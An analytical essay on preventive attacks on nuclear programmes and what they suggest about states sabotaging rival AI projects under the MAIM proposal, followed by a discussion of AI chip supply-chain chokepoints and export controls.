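Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found statistically that this was more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country building the facilities had a highly autocratic government, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter states.

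*Attacking the Atom*, a follow-up study by Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), examines 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. The table groups repeated raids together. Most of its entries come from Fuhrmann's survey in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The last entry is more recent, and IAI (2025), an Italian research institute, puts it in the same category as the earlier raids.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Already at war? | Result |
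|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | Yes | First raid failed; later ones delayed production |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Yes | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | No | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Yes | Varying damage |
| 1991 | United States | Many sites in Iraq | Yes | Heavy damage, but some sites escaped |
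| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona reactor, Israel | Yes | Missiles missed |
| 1993 | United States | Enrichment plant, Iraq | No | One method of enrichment badly set back |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Machine tool plant, Iraq | No | Part of a wider bombing campaign |
| 2007 | Israel | Unfinished reactor, Syria | No | Heavy damage; Syria bulldozed the rest |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Enrichment and other sites, Iran | No | Heavy damage; length of delay disputed |

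Few of these attacks fit the theory closely. The United States struck Iraq in 1993 to punish it for obstructing inspectors, and Iraq hit Bushehr as part of a campaign against economic targets. Of the attacks before 2025, Fuhrmann describes only Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007 as bolts from the blue.

Governments have considered many more attacks on nuclear programmes than they have carried out. President Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's programme in the early 1960s. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese facilities during the 1969 border crisis, and in the 1970s it asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. The United States prepared to risk war with North Korea in 1994 before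 the two governments reached an agreement.

Fear of the consequences did seem to matter in some of these cases. Indian officials worried about condemnation, and American officials judged that the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. This is hard to reconcile with the statistical finding that retaliation and condemnation make no difference. The discrepancy may arise because Fuhrmann and Kreps count serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks. Their data would then show what makes a government want to strike, but might not capture the consequences that persuade it not to.

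Past cases also show that a coming shift in power is not enough to cause an attack. Nobody attacked the British or French nuclear programmes. Israel had reason to suspect Algeria's reactors but did not attack them, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war against each other. Fearon's model assumes that countries always have something to fight over, but a friendly country may have little that a stronger neighbour would want to take.

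### Whether the attacks worked

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was officially civilian and under international inspection, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam would otherwise have built several bombs and used them against Israel. This fear of destruction was much stronger than the fear of a bad bargain in Fearon's model.

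Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq lost the centrepiece of its nuclear programme and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Critics reply that the raid made Iraq more determined. After 1981, its loosely organised effort became a much more focused programme to enrich uranium, much of it hidden from foreign intelligence. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

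The dispute over Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor is about what Iraq would have done without it. If inspectors and French technicians would have kept the reactor from producing plutonium for weapons, the raid removed a small danger and provoked a larger one. But losing the reactor must have slowed Saddam down if he would have sought a bomb by every route anyway. Historians have learned a good deal about the programme since 2003, but they still have to infer what he would have decided if Israel had left the reactor alone.

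Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that peacetime attacks generally delayed the target's programme modestly, and that wartime raids delayed it less because they often missed or lacked good intelligence. The successful attacks came well before a weapon was imminent. Such early strikes are the most likely to work, but they have the least justification under international law and are therefore the most likely to be condemned.

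Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's nuclear programme without the use of bombs. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, while the operators saw normal readings. Analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced.

Unlike the all-or-nothing war in Fearon's model, sabotage of this kind slows the shift in power, which gives the two sides more time to bargain over it. The same idea underlies MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. But Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by perhaps a year or so, and Iran and its opponents did not reach a lasting settlement in that time. The nuclear agreement came later, in 2015, and the United States left it in 2018.

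Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria. Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy, whereas Osirak and the Syrian reactor had each been the most important site in their country. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American forces hit the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked early assessment, to about two years, in a Pentagon estimate from July.

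Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. After the strikes, inspectors could not verify where it was, and Iran suspended cooperation with them. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that this made further attacks more likely, because Iran's opponents knew less about what it was doing. A strike that ends inspections can therefore give the attacker more reason to strike again, even if it weakens the rival.

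### Who attacked whom

The attackers in peacetime were nearly always the stronger side. Israel had a better air force than Iraq or Syria and, by most accounts, nuclear weapons. The United States was far stronger than Iraq or Iran. Israel and the United States were declining only in the sense that a rival was about to reduce their advantage.

Weaker and equally matched countries attacked nuclear sites only when they were already at war. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor days after Iraq invaded Iran, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor while American aircraft were bombing Baghdad. Both countries were already suffering most of the harm that war would bring, so attacking one more target added little to it. In peacetime, Egypt considered hitting Dimona in 1967, Libya wanted to do so in 1981, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian sites in 1984, but none of them did.

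Fearon's model can account for this if the declining state's share cannot fall below zero. Suppose a weak state has a 20 percent chance of winning a war now and no chance later. With *d* at 0.9, attacking is worthwhile only if *c* is below 1, compared with 4 for a state whose chance fell from 50 to 20 percent. At the same *d*, a state with less than a 10 percent chance of winning should never attack, because one period of full concessions is worth more to it than war. In practice, *c* is also higher for the weaker side, since a strong enemy can do more damage.

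There are exceptions outside the nuclear record, such as Japan's attack on Russia in 1904. Most European observers expected Russia to win easily, but the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at even if it attacked at once. Russian leaders had refused to compromise because they were sure Japan would not dare to attack. Japan won the war. A weaker state can therefore strike if it rates its chances higher than its enemy does, and the stronger state may not see the attack coming.

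The closest precedent for a country far behind in a decisive technology is the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that this monopoly might weaken their bargaining position. They stole the technology rather than attack American laboratories or factories, which none of their bombers could reach and return from. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed them detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

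The Soviet Union also acted as though it still had bargaining power. In 1948 it began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted nearly a year, despite the American nuclear monopoly. The United States had few bombs at the time, and the Red Army could threaten Western Europe with conventional forces, so the monopoly gave the United States less leverage than it otherwise would have.

The United States was also a declining state in Fearon's sense, since it could expect to lose its nuclear monopoly. Some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the government did not carry them out. It also let China test a bomb in 1964. These were two of the largest shifts in military power of the century, and the stronger side did not strike in either case.

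One reason may be that nuclear weapons are less useful for forcing concessions than governments fear. Fuhrmann cites his research with Todd Sechser on more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. If that is generally true, *p*₂ exaggerates how much a declining state will have to give up, and the case for attack is weaker than the model suggests. But a government has to decide whether to attack before it knows how its rival will use the new power, and no past weapon has given a state the kind of lead that some people expect from superintelligence.

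China's position is closer to the Soviet Union's than to Israel's. It trails a stronger rival that has nuclear weapons, and the cases surveyed include no peacetime attack by a weaker state on such a rival's weapons programme. China can also improve its prospects while it waits by hiring researchers, smuggling chips and copying published methods. Theft spared the Soviet Union a choice between war and lasting inferiority because a copied bomb was as good as the original. But a stolen AI model might be out of date within months if the leader's systems were already helping to build better ones, and a government that expected this would have less reason to wait.

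## The case for and against sabotage of a leading AI project

Sabotage takes less strength than war, so a state that would never invade a stronger rival might still try to damage its AI projects. In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, three Americans predicted that great powers would do this: Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They described a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after suffering an attack.

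### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a great power to fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and to try to disable the project before it succeeds. It could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the proposal treats physical attack as a last resort. If each great power can disable its rivals' projects, none can expect to reach superintelligence alone, and all of them slow down.

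Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters a country mainly by threatening to deny it the advanced AI it is trying to build, so in principle it can work even if the saboteur does no other harm. Nuclear deterrence relies instead on the threat of terrible punishment after an attack.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the proposal's forecast from its recommendation. The forecast is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone. The recommendation is to make this standoff more stable, on the grounds that the safest realistic path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while each can still disrupt the other.

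Someone can agree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that sabotage is likely but disagree that the resulting standoff should be preserved. For example, an official in Washington who expects Chinese sabotage may decide to fortify American data centres, which would weaken the standoff.

### How likely the standoff is

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the forecast into three claims and assigns each a probability. He assumes the United States leads and China is the saboteur, but the roles could be reversed, or Russia could take China's place.

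He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. He defines that loss as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI systems did most AI research. China would also suffer if the Americans lost control of their system.

If China does expect this, Delaney thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. China's main reason would be the commitment problem, since no American promise made today would bind a United States that no longer had to fear anyone. But it might hesitate to do something so far outside normal peacetime behaviour.

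One estimate gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if China attacked, rather than risk a world war. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might offer to slow its own AI work in return. But backing down would look weak, and American companies might be able to continue their work at better protected sites.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. The table shows how this result changes with different estimates, and divides the cases in which China attacks according to how the United States responds.

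| Estimates used | China attacks | China attacks and the US backs down | China attacks and the US presses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's own (70, 60, 60) | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| China less fearful (50, 60, 60) | 30% | 18% | 12% |
| China less willing to attack (70, 40, 60) | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| US less willing to back down (70, 60, 40) | 42% | 17% | 25% |
| Each estimate 10 points higher | 56% | 39% | 17% |
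| Each estimate 10 points lower | 30% | 15% | 15% |

A modest change of opinion on all three claims raises the answer from 15 to 39 percent, so people who roughly agree with Delaney about each one can still disagree about whether the standoff is a remote or a serious possibility.

The last column matters at least as much, because attacks that fail to make the United States back down are the most likely to end in war. Even on Delaney's own figures, two out of five Chinese attacks fail in this way. Suppose Washington publicly commits itself to retaliate, and this lowers China's willingness to attack and Washington's willingness to retreat from 60 to 40 percent each. The chance of a successful standoff drops to 11 percent, but the chance of an attack followed by American defiance stays at 17 percent.

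Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance of slowing AI by six months or more. His definitions imply a higher figure, because he counts an attack only if it causes a six-month delay, and the chance of that is 42 percent. The estimate also leaves out threats that succeed without China having to carry them out. It is best used as a rough guide to which assumptions matter.

### Whether leaders or laggards are the greater danger

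Under MAIM, the attack would come from the state that is behind. But Burdette and Demelash (2025), who examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They judge that war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms.

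Their framework has four variables: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival is coming anyway. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), who quotes the paper at length in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, the risk of an attack is highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, particularly if they think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a government that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

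Countries that attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime were nearly always stronger than their targets, which supports Burdette and Demelash. A country that already had AGI would also know that it worked, would be protecting something it possessed, and might have better tools for the attack. A country that is behind has to act against a stronger enemy on a prediction that AGI will work.

The argument that lagging countries might sabotage a leader rests on how little they have to lose. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia has no other way to compete. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes a similar point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He writes that a state losing the race might happily trade its rook for its opponent's queen.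 If China disabled the best American laboratory and the United States disabled the best Chinese one in return, China could still gain from the exchange, so the threat of an equal response would not deter it.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Burdette and Demelash's finding is mainly about war, while Delaney's 42 percent includes cyberattacks that might never lead to one. They also concern different times, since a leader can defend a monopoly only after it has one, but a laggard has most reason to act before then. Sabotage by the laggard may therefore be the earlier but smaller danger.

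### Seeing progress and drawing red lines

To stop a rival's AI project in time, a government has to know how advanced it is. Satellites can count missile silos but can't detect a new training method. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that measurements of AI ability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could draw different conclusions about the balance of power from the same system.

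Delaney replies that China has capable spies and American companies probably cannot keep them out. He also expects the decisive phase of AI progress to last months or years, which would give China time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough could still surprise China, though recent progress has been fairly steady.

Observing a rival's AI system is easier than predicting how it will affect the balance of power. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could have excellent information about American laboratories and still not realise that it needed to act.

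MAIM also depends on weak security, which governments don't usually want. Delaney suggests that supporters of the standoff should not aim for the highest level of protection against foreign spies, so that each side can monitor and disrupt the other's work without using force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if security improves anyway, covert sabotage and cyberattacks might stop working, which would leave missile strikes as the only threat and make the standoff dangerously unstable.

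Kreps and Brundage draw opposite lessons from this uncertainty in their chapters. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies to neglect safety and security. An open race would make it easier to observe what rivals have, but a faster race would not necessarily be more open.

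Even with perfect information, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as going too far. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, and a leader could add computing power gradually so that no single step seemed worth a confrontation. The most commonly proposed red line is AI that speeds up its own development. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of this may already be under way, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering in AI companies. If so, the world has begun to cross that line, and no government has publicly acknowledged it.

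Delaney collects replies to MAIM's critics, drawing on a later essay by Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja. One reply is that threats can work without a precise limit. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Another is that China could show where the limit is through sabotage itself. It would start with small attacks, so the United States would have time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

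Mueller's chapter somewhat supports the first reply, because an explicit red line encourages an opponent to go right up to it. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing, because NATO and Russia have decades of practice with such incidents and both can see where the aircraft is. Small attacks can communicate a limit only if the victim recognises them and correctly guesses what they mean. In AI, the United States might not know that an attack had taken place, let alone which research had provoked it.

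### Retaliation and the option of copying

A government that attacks secretly is less likely to face retaliation, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. This makes covert attacks harder to deter, but an attack small enough to hide may also do little damage. Mueller expects American nuclear and conventional forces to discourage any large attack on the country's AI industry, which has too many sites for a few limited strikes to cripple. A threat of nuclear retaliation is not believable below some level of damage, and nobody knows exactly what that level is.

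In the earlier calculation, the case for attacking depends heavily on the consequences of failure. Suppose China values a world without the AI transition at 100 and its expected position after the transition at 20, and that an attack has a 60 percent chance of making the United States back down. If failure leaves China with nothing, attacking is worth 60 and waiting only 20. If every failure leads to a nuclear war that China rates at −100, attacking is also worth 20. But if only one failure in ten leads to nuclear war and the others leave China with nothing, China would prefer to wait only if it rated the war below −1,000.

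Fear of escalation is therefore a good reason not to attack only if leaders think escalation is fairly likely or that nuclear war would be many times worse than losing their position. Many leaders probably hold that view of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

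Mueller suggests that, rather than sabotage American companies, China could let them reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. This may be the better option, since attacking the laboratories would destroy the research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private company.

Copying American AI works only if China can get the technology soon enough and run it at sufficient scale. Even with a perfect copy of an American model, China might remain far behind because it is short of chips. As long as Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier, copying takes far fewer resources than sabotage. If American companies learn to protect their models, China has less to lose by attacking. Better security in American laboratories could therefore increase the risk of sabotage while making it harder to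 carry out.

### What nuclear weapons still prevent

Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining state might attack, doubts the fear behind MAIM that a country with superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country able to destroy a few of its enemy's cities will remain extremely dangerous to invade, no matter how good the enemy's AI is.

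Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to survive. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, though vastly richer and better armed, has been unable to make it give them up. Fearon's argument implies that even if AI made the United States ten times richer, it still could not safely overthrow the North Korean government.

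Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for its survival might.

To escape this situation, the leader would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop every weapon the rival launched. Either task involves thousands of uncertain steps that must all succeed together on the first attempt. The leader could not rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire arsenal, so even a brilliant AI system would have no good data for estimating the chance of success. The rival could meanwhile add decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its control systems off outside networks and develop other means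 of delivery. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also concluded that AI was unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence.

A small chance of failure is enough to deter a surprise attack. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and an attack has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5 percent. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of almost 99.8 percent per warhead.

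If Fearon is right, China and Russia have much less to fear from American superintelligence, and sabotage loses most of its purpose. Delaney cites nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that China will expect to lose its power. Nuclear weapons also protect the country leading in AI, because they make its response to an attack more dangerous.

Fearon's argument covers only conquest and threats to a nuclear state's vital interests. AI could still help a country take disputed territory or win a limited war, and the argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon also admits that he does not know whether AI could suddenly let one side disable the other's military communications, which would make a conventional attack far more effective. And if AI makes existing nuclear forces less secure, even temporarily, governments may respond with an expensive and risky arms race.

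Fearon is also sceptical about planning for superintelligence at all, because nobody can say what it could do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Their criticism is fair, but it does not show that a disarming attack would be possible. Fearon's case is strong for AI that resembles a very capable version of present systems, but the evidence from past weapons is a weaker guide to AI far beyond human ability.

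### What leaders believe

A government acts on what it thinks AI can do. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will therefore affect the risk of attack more than the real rate of progress will.

Disbelief in superintelligence probably limits the danger for now. Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they see firm evidence, and they do not think China is yet set on racing to build it. But they also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is unlikely to reassure a country that expects to come second.

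Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that the US government could do much to curb such exaggeration, because AI companies are heard more widely and attract investment by promising enormous change. Clark sees a dilemma for people who expect such change. Convincing governments that AI will be immensely powerful may lead them to take its risks seriously, but it may also make them more willing to attack.

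### Attacks on data centres so far

There is no public evidence that any state has attacked a data centre to slow a rival's progress in AI. The nearest case came in March 2026, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel. Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain.

These centres sold general cloud services to businesses in the region. Damaging them hurt an American company and two US partners, but would have done little to delay the training of frontier models, most of which happens in the United States. The choice of targets fits an attempt to inflict harm in a war that had causes other than AI, rather than MAIM, whose purpose is to stop a bid for superintelligence.

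Mueller had anticipated this kind of attack. In his example, either the United States or China might strike the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan to weaken its economy or force concessions. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Such a war could also slow AI by interrupting Taiwan's chip production, even if neither side attacked any data centres.

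The Gulf strikes show that data centres are vulnerable and that a state at war may be willing to hit them. They provide no evidence about whether a government would start a conflict over AI, or whether the threat of doing so would persuade a leading state to slow down.

### Whether to keep the threat or remove it

Even if rivals are likely to sabotage one another, governments still have to decide whether to preserve that threat. Delaney compares three scenarios: a war triggered by sabotage, a long joint slowdown leading to a future shared with China, and an American race without interference.

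Suppose a slowdown would raise the chance of keeping superintelligence under control from 70 to 90 percent, and that threats of sabotage would produce this slowdown unless they caused a nuclear war. Suppose also that nuclear war and loss of control are equally bad, and that a shared future is as good as one led by the United States. MAIM is then better than an unopposed race if the chance of nuclear war is below 22 percent. If a slowdown would raise the chance of keeping control only from 85 to 90 percent, the limit falls to about 6 percent. An American official who valued a shared future at four-fifths of an American-led one should accept at most a 3 percent risk of nuclear war, even if the slowdown raised the chance of control from 70 to 90 percent.

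The case for MAIM therefore depends mostly on the danger of losing control of AI. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly safe anyway has little reason to risk nuclear war to slow it down. A government that fears only poverty or weakness would benefit from a delay only through what it did with the extra time.

RAND researchers have proposed ways to manage the competition without relying on sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr calls MAIM compelling but would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Restraint and assurance depend on promises that a rival can believe, which are hard to make for the reasons already given, but each country can build resilience by itself.

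*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy based mainly on resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new weapons that rivals might develop with AI. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AI develops, not to win the race or slow it, so it does not depend on predicting when superintelligence will arrive or who will build it.

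Burdette and Demelash also favour spreading AI development across protected sites with spare capacity, so that an attacker could not stop it by hitting a few of them. An attack would then take more resources and be less likely to succeed. But companies would have to pay for the extra capacity, and Mueller expects them to resist unless convinced of the need. If both sides successfully protected their AI development this way, it would also end MAIM, because neither could stop the other from building superintelligence.

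The most dangerous time may be while these protections are unfinished. New data centres take years to build, and a rival can watch the construction. If China believed that it could disrupt American AI in 2027 but not in 2030, it would have a reason to act sooner, even if American progress had not changed. Slow, one-sided protection could therefore push a real rivalry toward the mutual sabotage in Root's model.

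## Withholding supplies and closing markets

A country that makes something AI companies need can slow them down by refusing to sell it, and a country that buys their products can refuse to buy. Neither step requires sabotage or military force. Governments have long used export licences, tariffs and product rules against one another, so there is much more evidence about how these methods work than about sabotaging AI.

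### Power over a hub

When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many of the sanctions it reimposed applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in America. These sanctions were powerful largely because so much of the world's finance passes through the United States. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state gains this kind of power.

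Banks want to join the messaging system that other banks already use, so each new member makes it more attractive to the next. Over time, most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

The state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. As long as they agreed, the United States and its allies could monitor other states through financial messaging and cut them off from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor other states but had no domestic institutions for shutting them out.

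Farrell and Newman distinguish this from two older kinds of power. A state with a large market can threaten to close it, and a state that is a customer's only source of a good can threaten to stop selling it. All three kinds matter in AI. One Dutch company is a hub for the world's chipmakers, the EU has a large market, and China's power over rare earth metals comes mostly from its customers having no other supplier.

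### The supply chain behind an AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, according to *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026). It designs the chips but does not make them. A factory coats a disc of silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Another plant then mounts the finished chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip working.

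| Stage | Main holder | Share | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% | Over 10 years for the optics alone |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | 72.5% of contract chipmaking; about 90% of the most advanced chips | Three to four years to build one plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About 85% | 6–18 months to replace part of SK Hynix's output |
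| Photoresist | Japan | 75% to over 90% | No reliable estimate |
| Insulating film for chip packages | Japan (Ajinomoto) | Nearly all | Over 5 years |
| Refined rare earths | China | About 90% | 2–9 years |

TSMC's market share reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent. SMIC's revenue rose 20 percent that quarter, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), but it mostly makes older kinds of chips.

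The replacement times are much less certain than the market shares. Those for optics, film and memory come from *The Machine Behind AI*, an anonymous online guide. It notes that competitors have been trying to match Ajinomoto's film for more than fifteen years, so "over five years" may be too short. Estimates of Japan's photoresist share also differ. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) puts it at more than 90 percent, while pq-cybarg's *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war* gives Japan about 75 percent of the high-end product. Both sources are anonymous compilations.

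The memory estimate is short because it assumes only one company stops selling. SK Hynix has about 57 percent of the market, Samsung 28 and the American company Micron 15. If South Korea withheld the output of both SK Hynix and Samsung, Micron would have to make nearly seven times as much as it does now to fill the gap.

How quickly a cut-off took effect would also depend on what was withheld. If suppliers withheld memory, production of AI chips would stop once stocks ran out. Withholding new EUV machines would only slow the expansion of chip factories, because existing ones would keep running. Each machine takes about 18 months to build and costs more than $150 million, according to MacroPolo, so customers order well ahead. Refusing to service machines already in use would hurt production sooner. According to unconfirmed reports, ASML could even disable TSMC's machines remotely if China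 invaded Taiwan.

None of these measures would disable the chips that American companies already own. Withholding supplies would mainly slow the growth of computing power, and the companies could protect their most important research by diverting chips from paying customers.

Lesser-known stages of chipmaking can matter too. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* lists Singapore, which few people would call a chip superpower, as having 98 percent of the market for one class of assembly tools. But a large share of a small market gives little leverage if customers can quickly find another way to do the job.

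### Why a chokepoint weakens with use

Fishman, a former American sanctions official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sets three conditions for a true chokepoint. One country or a close alliance must have a near monopoly, buyers must be unable to find a substitute quickly, and cutting off supply must hurt the target far more than the supplier. Medical masks did not meet the second condition. China supplied about three-quarters of America's imported masks in January 2020 and then curbed exports, but American factories quadrupled their production of N95 masks within a year.

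Rare earths meet the third condition unusually well. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024, roughly 0.02 percent of its economic output. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 percent of the supply of one of them, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on how well manufacturers can adapt, but even a tenth of the estimated loss would be nearly eighteen times China's revenue from these exports.

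The Netherlands is in a much weaker position. ASML sold about €28 billion of machines and services in 2024, equal to around 2.5 percent of Dutch output, and most of its customers make chips for American companies. An embargo on those customers would seriously damage the Dutch economy.

Using a chokepoint also encourages customers to develop substitutes. Suppose a buyer would need four years to develop a substitute and a cut-off would cost it 30 a year until then, or 120 in total. Developing the substitute in advance would cost 20. A buyer that sees a 5 percent chance of a cut-off expects to lose 6, so it does nothing. After the supplier has imposed a cut-off, even briefly, the buyer may put the chance of another at 30 percent. It then expects to lose 36, so it pays for the substitute, and the supplier eventually loses both its leverage and its sales.

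In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Korean factories kept running, and the companies and their government found other suppliers or developed domestic ones. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

The possibility of a threat can have this effect even if no government has made one. Four American companies hold more than 70 percent of the world cloud market. Fishman reports that European governments are already paying for domestic alternatives and replacing American software in sensitive agencies, in case the US government uses that position against them.

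Most of the countries and companies that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain also depend on the United States. ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, and TSMC relies on American design software and equipment. Taiwan buys American weapons, and the United States keeps troops in South Korea and Japan. A government that withheld supplies from American AI companies would have to expect retaliation in any of these areas. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a preview of research based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, Dylan asks whether controlling a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage.

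A state therefore has to decide whether to hold its leverage as a threat or use it now. In Fishman's example of a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Washington should let China grow more dependent on American technology and keep the threat of a cutoff in reserve if it wants to deter the invasion, but cut off the technology now if it wants to weaken China beforehand. The Netherlands would face the same choice over AI. Its chipmaking machines are most useful in bargaining for access to AI while it keeps selling them, but it can slow AI development only if it stops those sales.

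### China's rare-earth controls

China has tested this kind of power more fully than any other country behind in AI. In December 2024 it responded to American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

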